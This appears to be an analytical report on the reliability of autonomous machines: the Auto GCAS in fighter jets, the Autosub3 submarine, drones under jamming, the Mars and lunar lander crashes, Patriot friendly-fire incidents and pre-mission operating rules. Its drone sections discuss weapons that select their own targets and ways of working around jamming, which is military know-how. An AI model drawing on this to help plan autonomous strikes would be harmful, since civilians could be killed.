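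Autosub3 returned from its missions beneath Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in 2009. Its return is consistent with a loss risk of about 20%, but it would also have returned half the time if the risk had been 50%. One campaign is too few to distinguish a good estimate from a badly wrong one. Testing the method properly would take dozens of campaigns, to check whether losses occurred about as often as predicted.

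Griffiths and Trembanis report that some earlier critics objected to statistics based on a single vehicle, and others to inferring losses from faults, which relies on judgements that "may be rife with speculative interpretation". Griffiths and Trembanis defend studying a single vehicle because its full history has value in itself. That seems right for that vehicle, whose faults tend to recur, but the history is less helpful for predicting how a different design would behave.

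The second criticism is harder to answer, because nobody can repeat an open-water fault under an ice shelf to see what happens. Adding more experts may not help if they all overlook the same things. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach to predicting risk of loss*, later treated the experts' answers as prior beliefs and adjusted them for the conditions of a particular mission. This avoids repeating the whole exercise whenever the ice is different, but the initial estimates still rest on expert opinion.

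### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control just before the aircraft would crash, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

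The automatic ground collision avoidance system gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored terrain map. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. The pilot keeps control until that path, allowing for a margin, is about to touch the ground. The system then starts the recovery, at what the US Air Force Research Laboratory calls "the last instant".

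The calculation resembles the stopping distance of a vehicle. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *γ*, the recovery starts after a delay *τ*, and the aircraft then bends its path upwards with a constant acceleration *a*, the height it loses is roughly

$$h = v\tau\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{a}$$

A trainee pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn at about 5,200 metres, and his F-16 went into a steepening dive under full power. According to AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the collision avoidance system took over at 2,670 metres, with the aircraft travelling at 335 m/s and pointing almost 55 degrees below the horizon. If the pull-up acceleration is 40 m/s², about four times gravity, the aircraft loses around 1,200 metres of height as it pulls up, and every second of delay adds another 270 metres.

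The pilot survived and later met the test team (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts this as the fourth confirmed save. A warning could not have helped him because he was unconscious. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had fitted six different manual warning systems to the F-16 before Auto GCAS, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

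That history explains why *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so they would soon come to dislike a system that seized the controls whenever the ground was close, and the system cannot protect a pilot who has switched it off.

The system must therefore take over later than a competent pilot would act, but early enough for the aircraft to recover. If pilots always start to pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, for example, the system can wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain. This window is narrow, and errors in the map or the predicted path shrink it further. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes years of small adjustments to the predictions, recoveries and height margins that widened the protection and reduced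 nuisance activations.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but these saves are easier to believe than most manufacturers' claims. The system takes over so late that the pilot would have had hardly any time to recover unaided, and flight recordings show what the aircraft was doing.

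The system had saved 9 aircraft by May 2020, when Defence Blog reported that more than 600 US F-16s carried it. If 600 aircraft had carried it from the start, the rate would be about one saved aircraft per 380 aircraft-years. The real rate was presumably higher because the Air Force fitted the aircraft gradually.

Neither count comes with the number of nuisance activations or the number of aircraft that hit the ground despite the system. AFRL claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but the list of saves can't confirm that. The right test would be to compare crashes per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system, the same measure that showed the manual warnings had failed. Air Force Times' *Life-saving software upgrade?* (2024) raises the question for one pilot who died, but a rate can't be calculated from a single case.

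Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. Several features of the problem make this design easier, and few robots in hostile settings have even two of them. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it years ahead. They know from flight tests how the aircraft responds to its controls. One recovery maneuver is right in nearly every case, and it lasts only seconds before the pilot can take over again.

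A change in the aircraft could still defeat the system. If damage halved the available acceleration to 20 m/s², the pull-up in the example would need about 2,400 metres. A system that still assumed 40 m/s² would start the pull-up 1,200 metres too low. Jamming of satellite navigation could also make the aircraft's position estimate wrong, although other instruments may cover a short interruption.

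### Drones under jamming

Jamming floods a radio channel with noise, so that a drone loses contact with its pilot, its satellite positioning or both. The remedies differ in how much they leave to software, though reports tend to call them all "autonomy". With automatic final guidance, a person flies the drone and chooses the target, and software steers the last part of the flight. With rerouting, software changes the path but not the purpose of the mission. With target selection, software decides what to attack.

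In Ukraine, final guidance is the best-established autonomous function. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks help the drones recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. The radio tends to fail on this last stretch because the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. The stretch is also short, which limits how much the scene can change after the pilot decides. But if a civilian walks into view after the link has gone, the pilot can't call the drone back.

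*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that some Ukrainian units use small groups of armed drones that decide among themselves which attacks first and when. The drones use software from the American company Swarmer. Deciding the order and timing of attacks is different from choosing what to attack.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that Russia has likely used a drone called the V2U that selects its own targets, and that civilians have died or been injured as a result. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for remote control in the V2Us they examined, but did find enough computing power to run the necessary software. These findings come from one side in the war. They are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but weaker evidence about how the drone picks targets, and they don't show how often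 it picks the right one.

Ukraine's use of final guidance shows that forces under heavy jamming find it useful, but doesn't establish a success rate. Such figures come mainly from the units that launch the drones and the companies that supply the software, which have the best records but also the strongest reasons to present them favourably. Independent observers can't follow the drones to the front to count successes.

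Even an accurate success rate for guided drones would need to be compared with the rate for launches without the guidance. Crews might save the guided drones for important targets, which are better defended, and this would make the guidance look worse than it is. They might also save them for clear days, when the cameras work well, which would make it look better. Choosing at random whether to turn the guidance on for each launch would make the comparison fair, but few commanders would agree to do this.

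An alternative to autonomy is to control the drone through an optical fibre that it trails behind it. Radio jamming can't break this link, so the pilot keeps control to the end, though the fibre limits where the drone can fly. In May 2026, Ukrainian pilots played the enemy in a Swedish-led exercise with troops from 11 other countries. The defenders tried to jam them, but two of the pilots told the Kyiv Independent, in *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*, that they had no trouble and never needed the fibre-optic drones they had brought. Whether a drone needs autonomy evidently depends on how good the jamming is, so results against one opponent may not hold against another.

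### Two demonstrations

On 16 July 2026, the American defence company L3Harris (2026) announced that it and Shield AI, which makes autonomy software, had tested automatic rerouting in flight. Uncrewed aircraft detected and analysed radio emissions that represented threats, and the software sent the aircraft behind them through a safer area without human input. The companies had tested this in simulation in February, and L3Harris (2026) said then that live flights with real emitters would follow.

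The flight was an advance on the simulation because real receivers have to cope with noise and reflections. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate. A system that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The threats that L3Harris describes as unknown were presumably unknown to the aircraft but known to the people who set up the test range. A real enemy could also respond by switching its transmitters off or adding false ones.

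A Swedish demonstration flown in January attracted attention in September 2026, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. It involved Scaleout and a drone from BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* states that the software distinguished several types of target and selected among them on board, without relying on a continuous radio link. The drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the mission took less than 320 seconds.

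This was target selection, but within limits that people had set. A pilot stood by to intervene, and Amir reports that the link stayed up throughout, so the flight did not test what the drone would do under jamming. In a later trial on a laboratory computer, Scaleout cut a connection completely, and the software kept analysing images and stored its results until the connection returned. Neither test involved a flying drone that had lost its link while an opponent tried to mislead it.

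Andreas Hellander, co-founder of Scaleout, argues that machine-learning systems lose their relevance without updates because threats and landscapes change (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025). The company's approach is to let each machine train on its own data and share only the changes to the model. This could shorten the learning delay considerably, but the model in use is then no longer quite the one that engineers tested, and a drone whose communications are jammed cannot receive the others' updates.

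### Large models far away or small models on board

More capable software might adapt better to surprises, but it needs more computing power than most drones carry. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes two options. A drone can send its data over a link to a large model elsewhere, which can make complex decisions, but an enemy can jam the link. Alternatively, the drone can carry a smaller model that needs no link but can do fewer things. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two.

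The large models can also be too slow. A hypothetical drone flying at 20 m/s would travel 40 metres before it could react if a distant model took two seconds to answer, including the time on the link. A small onboard model that answers in 0.05 seconds would reduce this to one metre, but might not recognise what the drone encounters. As with a robot and its operator, the small model could handle urgent reactions and the large one slower choices, as long as the drone can finish safely if the large model's advice stops. Because the link can fail at any time, someone would still have to verify the small model on its own.

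GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes current trends in hardware and efficiency continue, and GovAI stresses that it covers only whether the models fit. They must also become faster and more reliable. GovAI finds that general-purpose AI currently can't match human drone operators, and it advises the US military to keep training large numbers of them.

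### How much the engineers knew beforehand

The operating conditions of the four kinds of system varied widely in how unpredictable they were, which probably explains more of the systems' results than software quality does.

| System | Known before the mission | Could change without warning | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Shape of the ground, response of the aircraft | Damage, satellite positioning | Pull up |
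| Perseverance | Maps from orbit, images of nearby ground | Grip, ageing parts | Stop and wait for Earth |
| Autosub3 | Its own past faults | Ice, currents, new faults | Very little far under the ice |
| Drones under jamming | Maps, usual appearance of targets | Jamming, decoys, enemy tactics | Often none |

Auto GCAS and Perseverance have the most convincing records, but they also have the best maps and the clearest safe responses. Neither record is evidence that a similar monitor would protect a drone in battle. Perseverance's record is more instructive for other robots because its team often found that the ground differed from the maps. It suggests that a robot can cope with a bad model if it detects the problem and can wait safely.

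Autosub3's team knew less about the surroundings and could not rely on waiting, so it estimated the risk and decided whether to accept it. That approach would be much harder to use with drones, because an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it again, and the failure rate may then rise far above its past level.

### Losses that leave no record

A record can also be misleading because the worst outcomes are missing from it. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones into heavy jamming. It has video of 40 hits and 10 misses, and the other 50 drones vanish. If the unit counts only the flights with a known result, it will report an 80% success rate. The true rate could be from 40%, if every vanished drone missed, to 90%, if every one hit. Jamming cuts off the video as well as the controls, so the success rate is most uncertain in the conditions the autonomy is meant for.

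The missing flights can also distort a comparison between two designs. Suppose a second type of drone also has 40 hits but keeps sending video for longer, so the unit sees 40 misses and only 20 drones vanish. Its reported success rate is 50%, which looks far worse than the first type's, although the only known difference is that the unit sees more of its failures.

The captured V2Us that analysts study are a biased sample. They are mostly ones that air defences brought down or that failed to explode, and they may differ from those that reached a target. The Autosub fault list has a similar gap because it includes only faults that the vehicle survived long enough to report. A fault that always sinks the vehicle at once would never appear on the list, no matter how many experts assessed the other faults.

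For Auto GCAS, the missing cases are easier to find. Crashes are investigated, so anyone with access to the accident files could compare them with the saves. Nuisance activations are more likely to go uncounted, because a pilot who lands safely may not report them. Perseverance's record probably has the least bias of this kind, because the rover transmits its fault data to Earth and has not been lost. But it is a single successful rover, and a count of kilometres driven on Mars excludes every mission that failed before it could drive.

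A drone unit could remove much of the bias by recording each launch before take-off, along with the expected jamming and guidance type, and keeping the entry whatever the outcome. It could then publish a range of 40% to 90% instead of the single figure of 80%.

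## What accident investigations show

A service record can show how often a machine fails, but rarely why. Accident investigators work backwards from a single failure through the data to find out what the machine measured, what its software computed from those measurements, and when a different response could still have helped. In the cases below, the software's estimate of the machine's situation was wrong, often even though the sensors were working properly.

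### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission, but it crashed on 19 October 2016. An inquiry board, which included an engineer from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reconstructed the descent from data the lander had sent to an orbiter. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the board's timeline.

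| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| About 1 second later | Violent swinging exceeds the range of the motion sensor |
| 14:46:03 | The lander drops its front heat shield |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures distances correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts to use the radar for landing, despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
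| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The software switches the thrusters off, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

The motion sensor measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up the measurements to calculate which way it was pointing. When the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure, the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated direction was wrong by about 165 degrees, which would have meant the lander was almost upside down.

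The error became dangerous when the radar switched on. The radar measured the distance *r* to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this into an altitude:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

The altitude is *h* = *r* cos *θ*, where *r* is the distance and *θ* is the angle between the axis and the vertical. The true angle was less than 3 degrees, so *h* should have been almost equal to *r*. At an angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km.

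A consistency check on ESA's Schiaparelli lander detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After more than five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The software had no rule for checking the lander's calculated orientation. It calculated a negative altitude, which was below the height for releasing the parachute, so it released the parachute. The thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software switched them off based on the sum of the lander's potential and kinetic energy, which the negative altitude made far too low.

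The lander had enough information to reject this result. A radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground, and no lander can drop from 3.7 km to below the surface in a second. The board thought the lander might still have landed safely if its software had used the radar to work out which way was down.

Nobody on Earth could have helped, because only about 90 seconds passed between the sensor's overload and the thruster shutdown, and signals from Mars take minutes. Engineers had a better chance to prevent the failure before launch. They believed the warning flag would stay on for 15 milliseconds, but nobody recorded its actual duration when they accepted the sensor, and nobody tested an overload after delivery. At a hypothetical maximum rate of 180 degrees per second, the software would add less than 3 degrees in 15 milliseconds, but 165 degrees in nine tenths of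 a second.

The engineers had simulated many descents with randomly varied conditions, but all of these simulations used a parachute model that left out the way a parachute widens and narrows at supersonic speed. Running more of them would therefore not have revealed the problem. In a more detailed NASA model, the swinging exceeded the sensor's range in many cases. The board recommended adding worst-case calculations to the random simulations, checking that direction and altitude values are plausible, and providing backup methods of landing when some data are wrong.

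### A correct altitude that Hakuto-R rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a crater rim about 3 km high. The measurement was correct, but it differed so much from the software's estimate that the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

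The lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s and was upright, as planned, when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. The rim explains about 3 km of the error. ispace doesn't explain the rest, though errors in an estimate usually grow when no altimeter corrects them.

The rejected readings or a map of the rim could have corrected the estimate. The software could also have detected the error when the lander was still descending at an estimated altitude of zero.

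ispace's controllers had more opportunity to intervene than Schiaparelli's, because the descent lasted about an hour and signals to and from the Moon take only seconds. But ispace says the landing seemed to go as expected until about 1:43 a.m., the scheduled landing time. The controllers were presumably watching the lander's own altitude estimate, which was wrong but matched the plan. By 1:43 it was probably too late to intervene, because descending the remaining 5 km at 1 m/s would have taken 83 minutes, and a faster descent would have required fuel for braking.

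ispace itself changed the conditions by moving the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. According to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*, the company chose the Atlas crater because it seemed a more interesting destination. The simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. After the crash, ispace planned to revise the software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions.

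### When to reject a surprising measurement

ispace had a good reason to include the filter, which was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. The difficulty is that a broken sensor and a real change can produce the same surprising number. A filter that discards such numbers protects the robot from the broken sensor but hides the real change.

Whether a sudden jump in an altimeter reading is more likely to be a fault or real terrain depends on the route. Suppose an altimeter develops a fault that looks like a 3 km jump on one landing in 1,000. Over a plain, where the maps miss a cliff of that height on one landing in 100,000, such a jump is 100 times as likely to be a fault as a cliff. On a route that crosses a known 3 km cliff, the jump happens on every landing, so it is 1,000 times as likely to be real. Moving the landing site changed the correct response from rejecting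 the jump to accepting it, but the filter still responded as if the ground were flat, discarding the altimeter reading and relying entirely on its prior estimate.

Permanently rejecting the sensor made the error worse. If the software compares each new reading with an estimate that no longer uses the sensor, the gap never closes and the software rejects every later reading too. One remedy is to allow a larger gap the longer the robot has gone without an accepted reading, because its estimate becomes less reliable over time. With an initial limit of 500 metres that grows by 20 metres a second, the software would accept a 3 km jump after 125 seconds. But it would also accept a 3 km error from a broken sensor by then, and the lander would meanwhile descend using a wrong altitude.

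Simply trusting the sensor does not solve the problem either. Schiaparelli's software accepted its radar reading, which was correct, but the lander crashed because the software never checked the estimate it combined with that reading. In both landers, the software checked for errors in the altimeter but not in its own estimate, which was wrong. When the two disagree, the software should treat either one as possibly wrong.

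The checks that the Schiaparelli board recommended could also flag correct readings. They include comparing the altitude with a profile calculated before the flight and looking for impossibly large changes. These checks would have caught the false altitude on Schiaparelli, but similar ones on Hakuto-R might have flagged the true altitude at the crater rim, unless the engineers had updated the profile for the new route.

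Such checks are safer when used to delay irreversible actions until independent evidence agrees. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed in Oregon in December 2024 after their software wrongly detected a landing and switched off their propellers more than 200 feet (about 60 metres) up. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed faulty lidar readings, made worse by rain and by a software change that had increased the sensors' sensitivity. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of one NTSB record, also lists the probable cause as a false altitude after a software update. A fall from 60 metres takes about 3.5 seconds, so a remote pilot would have had almost no time to restart the propellers.

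Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches underneath that the ground pushed in. According to a source quoted in UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes*, the model's software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a faulty lidar could not have switched off the propellers by itself. However, two jammed switches could block the confirmation and leave the propellers turning after a real landing.

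Even a second sensor may not help if the same disturbance affects both. The NTSB found that an uncrewed prototype of Aurora Flight Sciences' passenger aircraft crashed in 2019 because it shook so much during landing that its ground-sensing system wrongly registered a touchdown and reduced the rotor speed. A second sensor that also responded to vibration could have given the same false reading.

### Ingenuity's last flight

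The problem on the last flight of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was too little data. Like Schiaparelli, the helicopter added up readings from a motion sensor, so errors accumulated. It corrected them by tracking features in 30 images of the ground a second, much as Perseverance tracks features, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025). Over smooth sand, it had few features to track.

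On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres on a short vertical flight. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter started to descend after 19 seconds, and about a second later its navigation system could no longer find enough surface features. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Photographs indicate that it was moving sideways too fast when it landed. JPL considers it most likely that the impact on a sloping sand ripple tipped the helicopter so abruptly that all four rotor blades broke.

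A small error is enough to cause such a landing. If the software misjudged the helicopter's tilt by two thirds of a degree, gravity on Mars would accelerate the helicopter sideways at about 0.04 m/s² without the software detecting it. After 12 seconds, the helicopter would be moving sideways at 0.5 m/s while its software calculated that it was descending straight down. That is about the highest speed the helicopter could tolerate, judging from a briefing reported by SpaceNews. Engineers said at the briefing that it had landed on the previous flight at 2.5 m/s, five times its design limit.

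That emergency landing, at 2.5 m/s on Flight 71, was the second of two warnings. The first came on Flight 70, in December 2023, when the navigation system began to have trouble as Ingenuity crossed what was, according to NASA, the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over. Nobody on Earth could have intervened in the last 12 seconds, but the team had almost four weeks between the first warning and the crash.

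It is less clear what the team could have done with that time. Ingenuity was already among the sand ripples, and the team made the last flight partly to find out where it had landed. Keeping it on the ground would have avoided the crash but ended its work as a scout. JPL had designed the navigation system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. The many successful flights that followed showed that the design worked well over textured ground, but they were little evidence of how it would perform over smooth sand.

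The investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features. Because they had so little data, they also recommended more reliable data transmission when something goes wrong. Steep local slopes may also have contributed, and Håvard Grip of JPL said that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before the landing instead of after it. The evidence for poor navigation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact order of events at touchdown.

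### The Patriot crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Because each battery had a crew, these cases test whether a person in the loop is enough to prevent such mistakes.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down the aircraft on the night of 22 March, killing both men aboard. The Tornado was starting its descent towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

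Several weaknesses had combined:

- The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those that Iraq was thought to have, so a descending aircraft could match them.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
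- Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the few seconds most drivers need to take over a car, so slow reactions were not the problem. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. They needed independent evidence, but nearly everything they had came from the system that had made the mistake.

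Patriot crews had also learned to trust the system, as people did in the experiments on over-reliance. Their training taught them to react quickly and engage early. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

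Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, show why this trust was misplaced. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably successfully. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about 1 in 20,000 missions, but almost one in five of the eleven targets in these figures. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had still made only two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been about 1 in 450 targets. Rapid, mostly automatic firing makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

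People could also have stopped the other two incidents. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that on 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The investigation found violations of launch procedures, but the published summary doesn't explain why both batteries made the same mistake. In the third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

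The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better identification equipment, information sharing between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry led to recommendations to test each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and to provide a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

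A more recent case suggests that operator control alone would not be enough. In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18s from their own carrier group for threats over the Red Sea and shot one down. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the incident. Janes reports that the Navy also blamed too little training with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did too little to challenge a mistaken decision.

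To correct a machine's mistake, a person needs information that doesn't depend on that mistake, and enough time and practice to use it. The crew that fired on the Tornado lacked that information. The *Gettysburg* had more people who might have objected, but they did not stop the captain.

### Accidents without a count of successes

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily see which warnings mattered. Before a landing, engineers have to choose which of hundreds of possible failures to guard against without that knowledge. A check for negative altitude now looks obvious, but the Schiaparelli engineers did not expect the sensor to overload.

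Inquiries also start from failures, so they miss the same weakness when it does no harm. The Schiaparelli board wrote that if the warning flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other root causes would probably never have come to light. Less serious incidents may get less attention. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes an Amazon MK30 drone that clipped an internet cable and landed safely. The aviation regulator looked into it, but the NTSB did not.

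Because investigations cover accidents and not successful landings, they can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose a filter like Hakuto-R's rejects an altimeter on 10 of 100 landings, correctly on nine and wrongly on one. Only the wrong rejection would cause a crash and lead to an accident report. An engineer who read only that report might remove the filter, which would save one lander but lose nine. The report would explain how the filter can fail, but not how often, and ispace's account includes no record of similar filters on successful landings.

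The Patriot figures are unusual because they include exposure, but the published summary omits how often operators questioned a false label and held their fire. That count would be the best measure of the crews' contribution. If they prevented 50 mistakes this way, a person in the loop was valuable though not sufficient, but if they prevented none, the crews added very little protection.

Engineers can partly fill this gap by testing proposed checks on recordings of missions that went well. JPL, for example, could take a rule that cancels flights over ground with too few features and see which of Ingenuity's earlier flights it would have cancelled. The rule would have prevented Flight 72, but if it would also have cancelled dozens of flights that landed safely, the mission would have lost much of its value.

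## Operating rules and assurance procedures

A rule that cancels flights over smooth sand lets engineers make the decision days before a flight, when they have time to debate it, rather than in the flight's last seconds. Operators can make many other decisions in advance too. But they can't know exactly what the robot will encounter, so a mission plan also needs rules for what to do when its assumptions are wrong.

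### What to decide before launch

The operating envelope comes first because the other rules depend on it. It lists the conditions for which engineers have verified the robot, such as the steepest slope or the strongest current. Farrell and colleagues, who also use the term operational design domain, observe that many robots in service are reliable only within such limits. They consider the limits sensible engineering in many cases because they make a robot safe enough to deploy. An envelope helps during a mission only if the robot can measure whether it is still inside, so "good visibility" has to be replaced with a condition the robot can check, such as finding at least 50 matching features in successive images.

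Limits on area and duration restrict how much can change after people approve a mission. Suppose an operator checks that nobody is within 500 metres of a site. A person walking at 1.5 m/s could reach it in about five and a half minutes, and a car at 15 m/s could reach it in 33 seconds. The operator can rely on the check for five minutes if the roads are blocked, but only half a minute if they are open.

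The plan should also list what the robot may do by itself and what needs an operator's consent at the time. Permission can depend on conditions. For example, a search robot might be allowed to push open a cool door by itself but have to ask before opening a hot one.

Each permission should have an expiry time. An operator needs a working link to withdraw a permission, but a permission with a time limit ends by the robot's own clock. An opponent who jams the radio can then prevent the operators from extending a permission but can't keep an outdated one alive. (The clock must not take its time from satellite signals, which an opponent can fake.)

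When a robot loses its communication link, it can carry on, wait, go back or stop. Farrell and colleagues report that, for the French Army's CoHoMa challenge, it is still an open question how to guarantee that a robot retraces its path after losing communication, or that it stops and warns its operator when it can't navigate. A robot that can neither communicate nor navigate can't warn its operator, so the plan also needs a rule for that case.

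Abort criteria define when the robot should give up its task. They must trigger an abort while the robot still has enough time, energy and protection to get out, just as a monitor must switch to the fallback controller before the robot leaves the recoverable set.

### A plan for a damaged pump hall

In an invented mission, a robot has to close a valve in a damaged pump hall, 150 metres from the entrance. It drives at 0.5 m/s, so the trip takes five minutes each way, and turning the valve takes one minute. Its electronics tolerate a total radiation dose of 10 gray, the unit of absorbed dose. The robot enters at 10:00 with this plan:

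| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Dose rate of at most 0.5 gray per minute |
| Area and time | Corridor and pump hall only, back at the entrance by 10:40 |
| Robot may do alone | Drive, take readings, finish turning the valve |
| Operator must approve | Starting to turn the valve |
| Expiry | No start after 10:30, because a repair crew opens the pipe at 10:45 |
| Lost link | Finish turning, wait 2 minutes, drive back 60 metres, wait up to 4 minutes, leave |
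| Abort | Leave when the total dose reaches 7 gray |
| Outside the envelope | Leave at once, whatever the other rules require |

The abort limit is 7 gray because the robot might reach that dose just after it starts to turn the valve. It would then need one minute to finish and five to drive out, which would add 3 gray at the highest permitted dose rate.

The normal phase goes as expected. The dose rate is 0.2 gray per minute, and the robot reaches the valve at 10:05. The operator compares the pictures with the drawings to confirm it is the right valve, and approves the start at 10:12. By then the robot has received 2.4 gray.

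A few seconds later, the link fails, and the robot continues without anyone having to make a decision. It finishes turning the valve because the planners decided that a half-closed valve would be more dangerous than a closed one. It then waits for two minutes and drives back 60 metres to a place where the signal was stronger, arriving at 10:17 with a total dose of 3.4 gray.

Then something shifts in the hall, and the dose rate jumps to 1.2 gray per minute. The last rule in the table makes the robot leave at 10:17, and it reaches the entrance with a total of 7 gray. Without that rule, it would wait for the link until 10:20, when its total reached 7 gray. The three-minute drive over the remaining 90 metres would then raise the total to 10.6 gray, more than its electronics tolerate. The abort limit, which was correct for the envelope, is too high outside it.

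The order of the rules matters because two of them conflict. The lost-link rule requires the robot to wait, and the envelope rule requires it to leave. If the planners had written both without ranking them, they would have left the choice to the software.

Even this plan assumes that the way out is no worse than where the robot is standing. If the new source were in the corridor, leaving could take the robot closer to it. The planners could also have decided that closing the valve was worth losing the robot, and told it to finish turning the valve even outside the envelope. People should make that judgment, and they can make it better the day before than while the reading is climbing.

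### What official documents require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies similar rules to weapons. A weapon with autonomous functions must complete its attack within a time and area that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing, but it can only end the attack if an opponent has jammed its link to the operator.

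Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces may use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

The directive requires engineers to test every change made after a weapon passes its first operational tests, to make sure the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. The department must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval.

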